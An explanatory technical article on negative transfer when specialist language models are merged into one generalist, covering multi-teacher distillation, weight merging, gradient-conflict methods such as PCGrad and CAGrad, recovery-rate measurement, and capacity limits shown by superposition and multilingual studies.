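# Negative transfer and conflicting specialists when many models are merged into one

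## Why are specialists merged into one model, and what is negative transfer?

Developers of large language models often train several copies of one model for different kinds of work, such as mathematics, programming or safe conversation, and then combine the copies into a single model. Each copy is a *specialist*, and the combined model, meant to do everything the specialists do, is a *generalist*. The generalist is often somewhat worse at programming than the programming specialist, or at mathematics than the mathematics specialist. When the other skills cause this loss, it is called *negative transfer*. Most direct evidence on language models dates from 2026, though researchers saw the same problem a decade earlier in programs that played video games.

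In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. A language model is a policy: the situation is the text so far, and the actions are the possible next *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that make up its output. The model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine these probabilities. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

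*Fine-tuning* means training an existing checkpoint further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, such as those with a correct final number or a program that passes its tests. In *distillation*, a *student* model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen *teacher* model assigns to the next token. These training signals carry different amounts of information. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, points out that an example text shows only which token came next, whereas a teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were plausible and how confident the teacher was. An RL reward is often one number for a whole answer.

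### Why developers train specialists apart and then want one model

RL needs different tools in each domain. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi and Peking University, lists automatic answer checking for mathematics, sandboxes for software engineering in which an agent edits and runs code, and scoring rubrics for creative writing. Training each domain separately lets teams choose their own rewards and settings and work at the same time. It also limits a restart to one domain. RL runs often need a restart after a change of settings, and in *joint RL*, which trains on all domains at once, every domain then has to start again from the beginning.

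When a model is trained on one domain after another, the skills it learns in one stage tend to decay during the next. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives this as the reason most leading labs moved to separate specialists that year.

A specialist on its own makes a poor general product, however. *KALAVAI* (2026) describes an experiment with a small model of 410 million parameters in which each of three specialists improved in its own domain but fell below the starting model in the other two. Offering users the whole set is expensive or slow. The Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each for its model Solar Open 2. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the twelve could not all fit in the graphics processors' memory at once, so during distillation the engineers kept one there and swapped in the others from ordinary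 memory as needed. A public service that kept all twelve on call would have to buy more memory or wait for the swaps.

Some tasks also need several skills at once. The company Reflection built its model Beam from two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic work (long tasks with tools) and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that automating an office workflow takes the first specialist's ability to coordinate many tools and the second's ability to follow complicated instructions, so either specialist alone would be weaker at part of the job.

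Many 2026 models learned from several specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent tasks, instruction following and other domains, and how a single model then learned from them. *Motif 3* (2026) documents a model trained from seven specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was made in a similar way. All these developers used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a teacher scores every token of it. With several teachers, the method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Hugging Face observes that the teachers are usually no bigger than the student, because they start from the same base and differ from it only by extra training in one domain.

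Distillation trains the generalist to imitate the specialists, but there are two other ways to combine them. *Weight merging* computes one set of weights directly from the specialists' weights, for instance by averaging them. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Not To Interfere* that the specialists' weight changes overlap and that combining them often degrades each specialist's abilities. *Routing* keeps the specialists' weights separate and sends each request, or each token, to one or a few of them, but this loses much of the memory saving.

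### Atari players and amplified assistants

Two groups tried the recipe on Atari games in 2015. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind trained a separate network by RL for each of ten games, then distilled the ten into one student. The student was four times the size of a single teacher and had a separate output layer for each game. It reached a geometric mean of 89.3% of its teachers' scores, with results ranging from 31.8% in Space Invaders to 154.7% in Seaquest.

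Distillation also beat joint RL. A single network trained by RL on three games reached 83.5% of the specialists' scores, while a student of the same design distilled from the three specialists reached 116.9%. In preliminary trials with all ten games, joint RL did no better than chance on most. Rusu and colleagues blamed "interference between the different policies", differences in reward scale between games, and the general instability of this kind of RL. Their experiments do not separate the three causes.

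In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) at the University of Toronto trained one network, no larger than a single teacher, to play eight games. They got the best results when the student chose the moves during training, so that the teachers corrected it in situations it had reached itself. On-policy distillation uses the same idea. They describe seven of the eight games as close to the teachers' level, though Crazy Climber reached only 59% of it and Space Invaders 68%. The eighth, Seaquest, reached about 27%, although it was DeepMind's best game. The two teams used different teachers, network sizes and scoring rules, so the contrast proves little by itself, but it counts against the idea that some games are inherently hard to merge.

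Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used compression for another purpose. They wanted to train an agent on questions too hard for a person to answer or judge. In their scheme, a person breaks such a question into smaller ones, several copies of the current agent answer those, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together are slower than a single copy but more capable. The agent then learns to predict the combined system's answers directly, new copies of the improved agent assist the person, and the cycle repeats. This scheme is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. If it works, one fast agent approximates a very large team.

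The tests used only five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed program stood in for the person. The agent learned them almost as quickly as an agent that saw the true answers. Two of the scheme's requirements also apply to merged specialists. The mix of training questions determines how the student divides its capacity, so the designer has to choose it carefully. Each round of compression also has to preserve what the person values, as well as correct answers. Puzzles about graphs and permutations cannot test that second requirement.

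### Worse than what?

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration that learning from another task can hurt if the tasks are too dissimilar. The idea stayed informal until Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, asked what the result is supposed to be worse than. Their answer fixes the training algorithm, $A$, and runs it twice. One run gets data $T$ for the skill in question plus data $S$ from elsewhere; the other gets $T$ alone. With $R_T$ for the expected error on the skill, the *negative transfer gap* is

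$$R_T(A(S,T)) - R_T(A(\varnothing,T)).$$

A positive gap is negative transfer. Comparing the first run with the best possible method for $T$ would be misleading, because the difference might come from the method rather than the extra data.

The Atari results look different under this definition. In Q\*bert, the ten-game student scored 132.9% of its teacher's result, but a student that learned only Q\*bert, in a smaller network, scored 155.0%. The other nine games may well have lowered the ten-game student's score, even though it beat its teacher. In Space Invaders, the ten-game student scored only 31.8% of its teacher's result. A student a quarter of the teacher's size that learned Space Invaders alone scored 78.6%, which suggests that some of the loss came from distillation itself rather than from the other games. The network sizes differ in both comparisons, so neither is a clean measurement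 of the gap.

For joint RL on language models, the right baseline is the specialist, which went through the same kind of training on one domain. For distillation, it would be a student that learned from one specialist alone. Ma and colleagues' main comparison includes only the starting model and the specialists, not such a student. When their distilled generalist falls short of a specialist, the reason could just as easily be imperfect copying as *interference*, the general term for processes by which one skill damages another in the same network.

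*Model Merging* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for each question. A question counts as negative transfer if at least one source model answered it correctly and the merged model fails. The rate is the number of such questions divided by the number that at least one source model got right. This measure is good for finding lost knowledge, but it also counts every lucky guess by any source as knowledge. A merged model can score higher on average than each of its sources and still have a high rate.

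The baseline also depends on the amount of training. Wang and colleagues note that extra data can hardly hurt a learner with almost no data of its own, while even slightly different data can hurt a learner that has plenty. A specialist that has just finished a long RL run is similarly a hard baseline for the merged model to match.

### Different inputs, different outputs, missing context

Wang and colleagues identify the root cause of negative transfer as a divergence between two joint distributions of inputs and outputs. Each joint distribution combines how often inputs occur, $P(x)$, with which outputs go with each input, $P(y \mid x)$. It matters a lot whether specialists differ in $P(x)$ or in $P(y \mid x)$.

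Atari specialists see entirely different inputs. No screen from Pong appears in Q\*bert, so a large enough network could in principle play each game exactly as its specialist does. Any loss in performance comes from sharing weights, and the games shared about 90% of them in DeepMind's three-game network. Specialists in mathematics and programming also see mostly different inputs. More capacity or better training can reduce the loss in such cases, because the specialists' answers don't contradict each other.

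Suppose a safety specialist refuses a certain question about picking locks with probability 0.9, and a helpfulness specialist refuses it with probability 0.1. A generalist can't match both, however large its network is. If the developers don't decide which specialist should prevail, the details of the training procedure will. This kind of conflict could arise when Reflection's engineers distilled Beam, because for some families of tasks a coin toss decided which of two specialists scored each attempt. Wherever the two disagreed on a prompt, the student received both signals.

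Other disagreements disappear once the prompt contains enough information. For example, one specialist might be trained to answer clinicians and give exact drug doses, while another is trained to answer the public and recommend seeing a doctor. They contradict each other when the prompt contains only the question, but both can be right when it also says who is asking. The specialists differ on $P(y \mid x)$ but would agree on $P(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the missing information, here the type of reader. The remedy is to add $c$ to the input rather than average the two answers, which would serve neither reader.

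The model must also learn to tell from context which behaviour is appropriate. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an example from the training of the conversational specialist, before any merging. Some of its data came from tool-use tasks in which a simulated user withheld information, so it was right to ask follow-up questions. The specialist then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. The two behaviours did not conflict, because each belonged to a different setting, but the habit spread from one setting to the other until the team penalised it.

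### Measuring what survives

A common measure of a merge is the *recovery rate*, the share of the specialists' gain over the starting model that the generalist keeps:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{generalist}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}}.$$

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real faults in software. Ma and colleagues' starting model solved 35.80% of its 500 tasks, their software specialist 51.20% and their distilled generalist 50.40%. The recovery rate is (50.40 − 35.80) / (51.20 − 35.80) = 0.95. A rate of 0 means the merge gained nothing over the starting model, 1 means it matched the specialist, and a negative rate means it did worse than the starting model. Each model attempted each task once, so the missing 5% is a difference of four tasks.

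The rate doesn't show the cause of a shortfall, but it is more informative than a plain ratio of scores. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merged six specialists whose scores averaged 73.67. Their starting model averaged 70.10, so by plain ratio it had 95% of the specialists' score before any merging. DeepMind's 89.3% for Atari is also a plain ratio.

Papers also differ in how they combine domains. Ma and colleagues compute a rate for each domain and average the rates, so that a domain with a lot of room for improvement does not dominate. Liang and colleagues average the scores first and compute a single rate from the averages. They argue that a single domain's rate is very unstable when its specialist barely improves on the starting model. Their agentic specialist gained only 1.66 points, so a chance fluctuation of half a point would change its rate by 0.30.

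Both choices are defensible, but figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, and the choice can change which method scores higher. With the averaging Ma and colleagues use, joint RL scores 0.88 and their better weight merge scores 0.86. If the same results are pooled as Liang and colleagues do, joint RL still scores 0.88, but the weight merge scores 0.90.

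## Do the specialists' gradients conflict, and does that explain the losses?

One long-studied explanation for a recovery rate below 1 is that a change to the shared weights that improves one skill makes another worse. This can happen when one network learns several skills together, through joint RL or distillation from several teachers, but not during the specialists' own training, because each specialist has its own weights.

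### The cosine test

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model does on a task. In RL the loss is the expected reward with its sign reversed, and in distillation it is a distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on task $i$ for a network with weights $\theta$. Its *gradient*, $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$, has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. With several tasks, the usual objective is a weighted sum:

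$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i g_i.$$

A step of $-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, changes task $i$'s loss by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot d$. The inner product $g_i \cdot d$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If the step serves task $j$ alone, then $d = g_j$, and task $i$ gets worse whenever $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative. The standard test divides by the two lengths to get a cosine between −1 and 1:

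$$\cos \phi_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

A negative cosine is the usual definition of *gradient conflict*.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and its two tasks have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. The cosine between them is −0.89. If both tasks count equally, $d = g_1 + g_2 = (-1, 1)$, so $g_1 \cdot d = -1$ and $g_2 \cdot d = 3$. Task 2's loss falls by $3\eta$, but task 1's rises by $\eta$. The total still falls by $2\eta$, and no other step of the same length would lower it faster.

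Now let $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$. The cosine is −0.45, so the gradients still conflict. But the sum is $(0.5, 1)$, which lowers task 1's loss by $0.5\eta$ and task 2's by $0.75\eta$. A negative cosine is therefore not enough to show harm. For small steps, the plain sum hurts task 1 only if

$$\cos \phi_{12} < -\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}.$$

Two gradients of equal length cannot meet this condition. The harm in the first example occurred only because the gradients conflicted and the second was more than twice as long as the first.

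### Editing the gradients

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), computes a separate gradient for every task and compares it with the other tasks' gradients in random order. Where the cosine is negative, it replaces $g_i$ with

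$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

which is at right angles to $g_j$. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. In the first example, $g_1$ becomes $(1, 0) + 0.4 \times (-2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)$, and $g_2$ becomes $(-2, 1) + 2 \times (1, 0) = (0, 1)$. Their sum, $(0.2, 1.4)$, improves both tasks.

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, considers every weighted average of the gradients and uses the shortest one. Unless that vector is zero, a small step against it lowers every task's loss. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, which stays closer to the ordinary average gradient, $\bar g$. It finds the step that does most for the worst-served task within a limited distance of that average:

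$$\max_d \min_i\, g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - \bar g\| \le c\,\|\bar g\|, \qquad 0 \le c < 1.$$

For the first example, the methods give these results:

| Method | Weights on $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Direction $d$ | Fall in task 1's loss, in units of $\eta$ | Fall in task 2's loss, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| PCGrad | 3 and 1.4 | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 |
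| MGDA | 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | 0.85 and 0.5 | (−0.15, 0.5) | −0.15 | 0.79 |

CAGrad still hurts task 1 here, though less than the plain average would, because its limit keeps its update too close to that average. Every method in the table produces a weighted sum of the original gradients. Any fixed weights that favour task 1 by a factor between 2 and 2.5 would also improve both tasks at this point.

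No method can help both tasks when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, since any step that lowers one loss raises the other. PCGrad and MGDA then stop, while CAGrad keeps lowering the average loss by letting one task's loss rise. The lock-picking question from the previous section is an example. Suppose refusal is a single yes-or-no choice and the student refuses with probability 0.5. The specialist that refuses with probability 0.9 pushes the student's probability up, and the one that refuses with probability 0.1 pushes it down. Both push through the same output, so their gradients are exactly opposed, however many weights the network has.

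Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients is harmful only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves steeply. They called this combination the "tragic triad". Steep curvature makes the estimate $-\eta\, g_i \cdot d$ unreliable, so a step lowers the dominant task's loss less than expected and raises the other task's loss more than expected.

PCGrad's strongest results came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With PCGrad, a single network learned all ten tasks in one version of the benchmark and about 70% of the fifty in another. Without it, a single network learned fewer than half in each. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty, so in this case sharing a network saved data once PCGrad had reduced the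 interference between tasks.

It is less clear whether PCGrad worked for the stated reason. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that the random order of its projections matters a lot in practice. Removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may therefore not always be the right approach.

### Would better weights do as well?

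*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with an equally weighted sum of the task losses. The researchers ran every method in the same code on two-digit images, forty attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and the sets of ten and fifty robot tasks. Every method could use standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and a penalty on large weights. The researchers chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, which several earlier papers had not done.

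No method consistently beat the plain sum. On the fifty robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The plain sum was also much faster, because it needs one gradient of the total loss rather than one per task. On the face data, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the training set. A run on the fifty robot tasks took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

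This contradicts Yu and colleagues' result on the same robot benchmark. Kurin and colleagues believe the earlier plain-sum baseline did badly because it did not normalise rewards. Tasks with larger rewards produce larger gradients, so leaving rewards unscaled in effect gives those tasks more weight. DeepMind's researchers had suggested that differences in reward scale might be one reason joint RL failed on Atari games.

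Kurin and colleagues also suggest why editing gradients sometimes seems to help. They prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the tasks' weights at every step, as in the table above. With more than two tasks, its random ordering makes these changes partly random, and such noise often reduces overfitting. On the face data, without protection against overfitting, the plain sum and most of the other methods drove the training loss of every task close to its minimum. The network could evidently fit all forty tasks at once but did less well on new images. The special methods delayed overfitting, but stopping the plain sum earlier worked as well. The team also changed a method that masks gradient entries with conflicting signs so that it ignored the signs, and the results hardly changed.

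A concurrent review by Xin and colleagues, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), tuned the weights in the sum and reached a similar conclusion. According to Kurin and colleagues' summary, tuned weights match the special methods on both the training data and new data.

Neither result rules out negative transfer. Kurin and colleagues compared ways of training one network on all the tasks, but they did not compare that network with a set of specialists. They mostly reported averages over tasks, which can hide damage to a single skill, and they accept that the plain sum may fail in settings they did not try. Their work does undermine the inference that if an anti-conflict method reduces a loss, conflict must have caused it. Such a method also changes the weights and adds noise, and either could explain the improvement.

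The disagreement continued in later work on images. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, call the role of gradient conflict a matter of debate and cite an argument that it can improve generalisation. They experimented with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found that giving each task its own copy of the most conflicting layers led to overfitting. Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues (2026), in *CRLoMTL*, had more success separating the tasks less. Each task trains its own small set of extra weights, which the method repeatedly fuses into one update. The fused networks beat single-task networks by up to 5.03% on one benchmark of indoor scenes.

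### Fine-tuning one model on eight languages

In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured gradient conflict directly in language models. They translated 1,630 conversations and reasoning examples into eight languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili, and treated each language as a task. In Llama-3-8B, which started with weaker multilingual skills, the cosines between the languages' gradients varied widely and were often negative. In Qwen3-8B-Base, they were positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. Conflict was most frequent in certain layers, often the early or late ones.

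The measure of conflict by layer probably overstates the problem. It counts a training step as conflicting if any pair of languages has gradients with a negative cosine similarity, and eight languages form 28 pairs. If each pair conflicted by chance in only 5% of steps, independently of the others, about 76% of steps would count. Each language's gradient was also noisy, since a batch of 128 examples leaves only 16 per language.

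The team then applied MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad to one block of weights at a time, as training computed each block's gradients. This avoids storing a complete gradient for every language and largely answers the objection about time and memory. Training time on Llama-3-8B rose from 0.6 hours to between 0.7 and 0.8. Peak memory use stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the two Qwen3 models where the team measured it.

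The fairest baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of each language in every batch. The three methods beat it by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average over the eight languages, across four models. In a separate translation experiment with four languages, the best method for each model gained 3.1 to 4.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning when translating into English. Balancing the languages had almost no effect in that experiment.

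These gains are consistent, but several details suggest that conflict is not the whole explanation:

- Llama-3-8B had far more conflict than Qwen3-8B-Base, yet the average gain over the balanced baseline was about the same, 1.3 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen.
- Following the boundaries between layers brought no advantage over blocks of arbitrary size, even though conflict was concentrated in particular layers.
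- On five languages that were absent from training, the methods gained 0.9 to 2.7 points. Those languages supplied no gradients to conflict with. Better Italian may help with Spanish, but less overfitting or less forgetting would produce the same pattern.

Hoang and colleagues weighted all languages equally in the baseline and evaluated the final checkpoint after three passes through the data. They report no comparison with tuned weights or early stopping, the two low-compute alternatives that had done as well in the 2022 studies.

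### Two teachers pulling on one student

Multi-teacher distillation offers a closer test of conflict between specialists than evidence from languages does. Several teams have adapted it to reduce conflict. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) lists versions that account for how reliable each token's signal is, restrict updates to a subspace or project the updates. Not all of this work concerns gradients. For example, *Open-MOPD* (2026) tests teacher disagreement by comparing token probabilities.

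Chen, Ou and colleagues at the Chinese company Kuaishou measured gradients in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026). Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on role-play had lowered its average on nine general benchmarks from 53.39 to 30.88. To restore the lost skills, they trained a student that started as a copy of this specialist, using the original model as the teacher on general prompts and the specialist as the teacher on role-play prompts. They ran a parallel experiment with an 8-billion-parameter medical model.

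During ordinary MOPD, the inner product between the two teachers' gradients was negative most of the time. Much of this may result from the setup. The student starts as a copy of the specialist, so the specialist's gradient is zero at first. Once the general teacher moves the student away, the specialist's gradient pulls it back. The gradients would oppose each other this way even if some set of weights could satisfy both teachers, and the student's role-play score did end slightly above the specialist's.

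The proposed remedy, CaMOPD, trains the student for three steps with the general teacher and then one with the specialist, instead of mixing both in every step. It also focuses on answers where student and teacher differ most, and doubles the general teacher's signal on them. The average general score rose from 43.78 with ordinary MOPD to 49.07 with CaMOPD in the role-play experiment, and from 42.29 to 45.84 in the medical one.

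Chen and colleagues also added the components one at a time, which makes it possible to see how much came from keeping the gradients apart:

| Training | General average, role-play | General average, medical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MOPD | 43.78 | 42.29 |
| Mixed steps, three general samples per specialist sample | 46.10 | 43.19 |
| Separate steps in the same ratio | 46.51 | 44.63 |
| Separate steps, stronger general signal | 47.21 | 44.94 |
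| Full CaMOPD, with selection of answers | 49.07 | 45.84 |

Separating the steps added 0.4 points in the role-play experiment and 1.4 in the medical one, closing about 6% and 14% of the remaining gap to the original model. In the role-play experiment, the mixed version with three general samples for every specialist sample already beat ordinary MOPD by 2.3 points, probably because a larger share of general prompts has much the same effect as a larger weight in the sum. The medical result is better evidence for the conflict explanation, since separating the steps helped more there than changing the mix. Conflict doesn't explain most of the lost skill in either experiment.

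### Projecting onto a teacher's direction

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, also use a projection, but for a different purpose. Their method, OPRD, trains the student by RL on automatically checked answers and uses small specialists to speed this up. At each token it compares a specialist's scores for the possible next tokens before and after that specialist's own RL training. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $d$ that represents what the specialist learned. OPRD then changes the student's RL gradient $g$, taken with respect to those same token scores, to

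$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\, d.$$

With the default $\lambda = 0.5$, the part of $g$ along the specialist's direction grows by half, and the rest stays the same. OPRD enlarges this part even when $g$ points against the specialist, although it phases in the change gradually for that case. The student therefore never has to imitate the specialist, and can move beyond it when the rewards favour that. Unlike PCGrad, which compares the gradients of two tasks and removes a component, OPRD compares one task's gradient with the direction of that task's own specialist and enlarges a component, so it never checks whether two tasks conflict.

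In the multi-teacher experiment, the four specialists had 4 billion parameters each, and each specialized in one kind of puzzle. The student had 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five checkpoints during training, OPRD scored 58.77, joint RL 47.68 and MOPD 43.10. The specialists averaged 44.65. Park and colleagues suggest that OPRD may reduce interference between tasks.

Their other results show little sign of interference that OPRD could reduce. In separate experiments, they trained students of the same size by RL on one puzzle type at a time, and these students averaged 41.81. The joint-RL student did better on all four types, even though it had seen about half as many examples of each by the checkpoints used in the average. It also took twice as many update steps, so the comparison is not exact. These puzzles look like positive transfer under Wang and colleagues' definition, which compares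 joint training with training on one task alone. Faster learning on each task is a simpler explanation for OPRD's lead.

### Cause or symptom?

Gradient conflict can damage a skill when training misses a step that would have helped every task. One task's gradient may be so large that it dominates the sum, or the steps may be too large for a steeply curved loss. The skill may recover later, because the dominant gradient usually shrinks as its task improves, but it won't if training stops too early or gets stuck. Developers can easily test for this by changing the task weights, the reward scale or the step size. If the skill comes back, the problem was the balance of training, and they don't need to edit gradients.

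Late in training, conflict is more often a symptom. At any minimum of the weighted sum, the weighted gradients add up to zero:

$$w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0.$$

When a network is fully trained on two tasks, their gradients are either both zero or exactly opposite. So if the network cannot satisfy both tasks, the gradients conflict as strongly as possible, whatever the reason. Editing the gradients at that point can only replace one compromise between the tasks with another.

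Work on language models so far shows that gradient conflict is common, but not that it explains most of the performance generalists lose. The missing experiment would compare a generalist trained with carefully tuned weights, a generalist trained with edited gradients, and students that each learned from a single specialist. If the gradients still conflicted after tuning, the remaining explanations would be that the network has too little capacity for all the skills or that the specialists produce different outputs for the same input.

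## How many skills can one network hold?

A network may also be too small for everything it has to learn. A *capacity limit* restricts what any setting of the weights could achieve, so better training cannot remove it. In an optimisation failure, good weights exist but training does not find them.

Simple counting shows that a limit must exist. A network with $W$ parameters (individual weights) of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, and therefore at most that many behaviours. Suppose it should be able to learn any assignment of $V$ possible answers to $K$ questions. There are $V^K$ such assignments, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) derives from this the requirement

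$$bW \ge K \log_2 V.$$

A network needs at least 10 million bits, or 625,000 16-bit parameters, to store arbitrary answers to a million questions with 1,024 possible answers each. Most skills have patterns, so one rule can cover many questions.

### Features that share space

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often treat a *feature*, such as "this text is French", as a direction in that space. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other in $n$ dimensions, but a network can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

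In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually all present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

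Superposition causes interference between features. When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones −0.81. If one feature is present with strength 1, its two neighbours also appear present with strength 0.31. The network can filter out this weak signal. But if two non-neighbouring features are both present with strength 1, each appears with a strength of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them appears with a strength of 0.62. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. That may favour combining specialists in different domains, though Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

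Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found evidence that the toy network's results do apply to language models. In their version of the toy network, when many features overlap, both the squared overlap between them and the loss are inversely proportional to the network's width. Four families of open language models fit this pattern. If it holds in general, a crowded network makes larger errors on everything rather than running out of room at a fixed number of skills.

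### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies that gave each person random details, such as a birth date, university and employer. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits they contained. Networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, provided each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the researchers estimate for English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

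In some of their other experiments, the networks stored less than they had room for, so the results don't measure capacity limits. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, networks stored 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one then cut the useful knowledge stored by a factor of 20. With 1,000 appearances, the junk cut it by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

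Later estimates of the constant differ. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels. The figure evidently depends on the network and on what it memorises.

A specialist's RL training probably adds far less than this. If the reward only marks each of a million answers as right or wrong, the rewards contain at most a million bits of information, less than 0.01% of 14 billion bits. The argument is rough, since a skill may require complicated computation as well as storage, but it suggests that large models have room for what several specialists learn through RL.

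### The curse of multilinguality

The best measurements of capacity come from multilingual models, where each language is a skill and researchers can vary the number of languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether they could judge if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved results, especially for languages with little text. Beyond that, accuracy fell for all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues called this the *curse of multilinguality*.

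They then made the networks wider. Increasing the width from 768 to 960 let a 30-language model match the 7-language one, but 1,152 was not enough for 100 languages. The team attributed this to the vocabulary, a fixed list of 150,000 tokens that all the languages shared. In another experiment with 100 languages, a larger vocabulary raised accuracy by 2.8 points with the same total number of parameters. So how a network divides its parameters matters as well as how many it has.

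In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) separated the possible causes more carefully. They compared each multilingual translation model with a model of the same size trained on only one language pair. In one experiment, English to Spanish made up 20% of the training data. Interference was severe in networks of 11 and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, the other languages improved the Spanish translations. Interference depended mainly on the size of the model, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the total. The other languages' similarity to Spanish made little difference, as did their number when their total amount of data stayed the same.

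Developers usually control these shares with a *sampling temperature*, $T$. If a language makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, training samples it in proportion to $p^{1/T}$. With two languages at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1 keeps those shares, while a temperature of 5 changes them to about 61% and 39%. In the two smaller networks, a higher temperature mostly helped languages with little data and hurt those with a lot. In the two larger ones, temperatures of 1 or 2 were often better for both groups than the usual 5. Shaham and colleagues suspect that poor settings caused some of the severe interference in earlier studies.

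### A scaling law for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on the trade-off. Their study covers 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $K$ languages and sees $D$ tokens of each, they fitted the loss on one language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \phi = 0.11,\quad \psi = -0.04.$$

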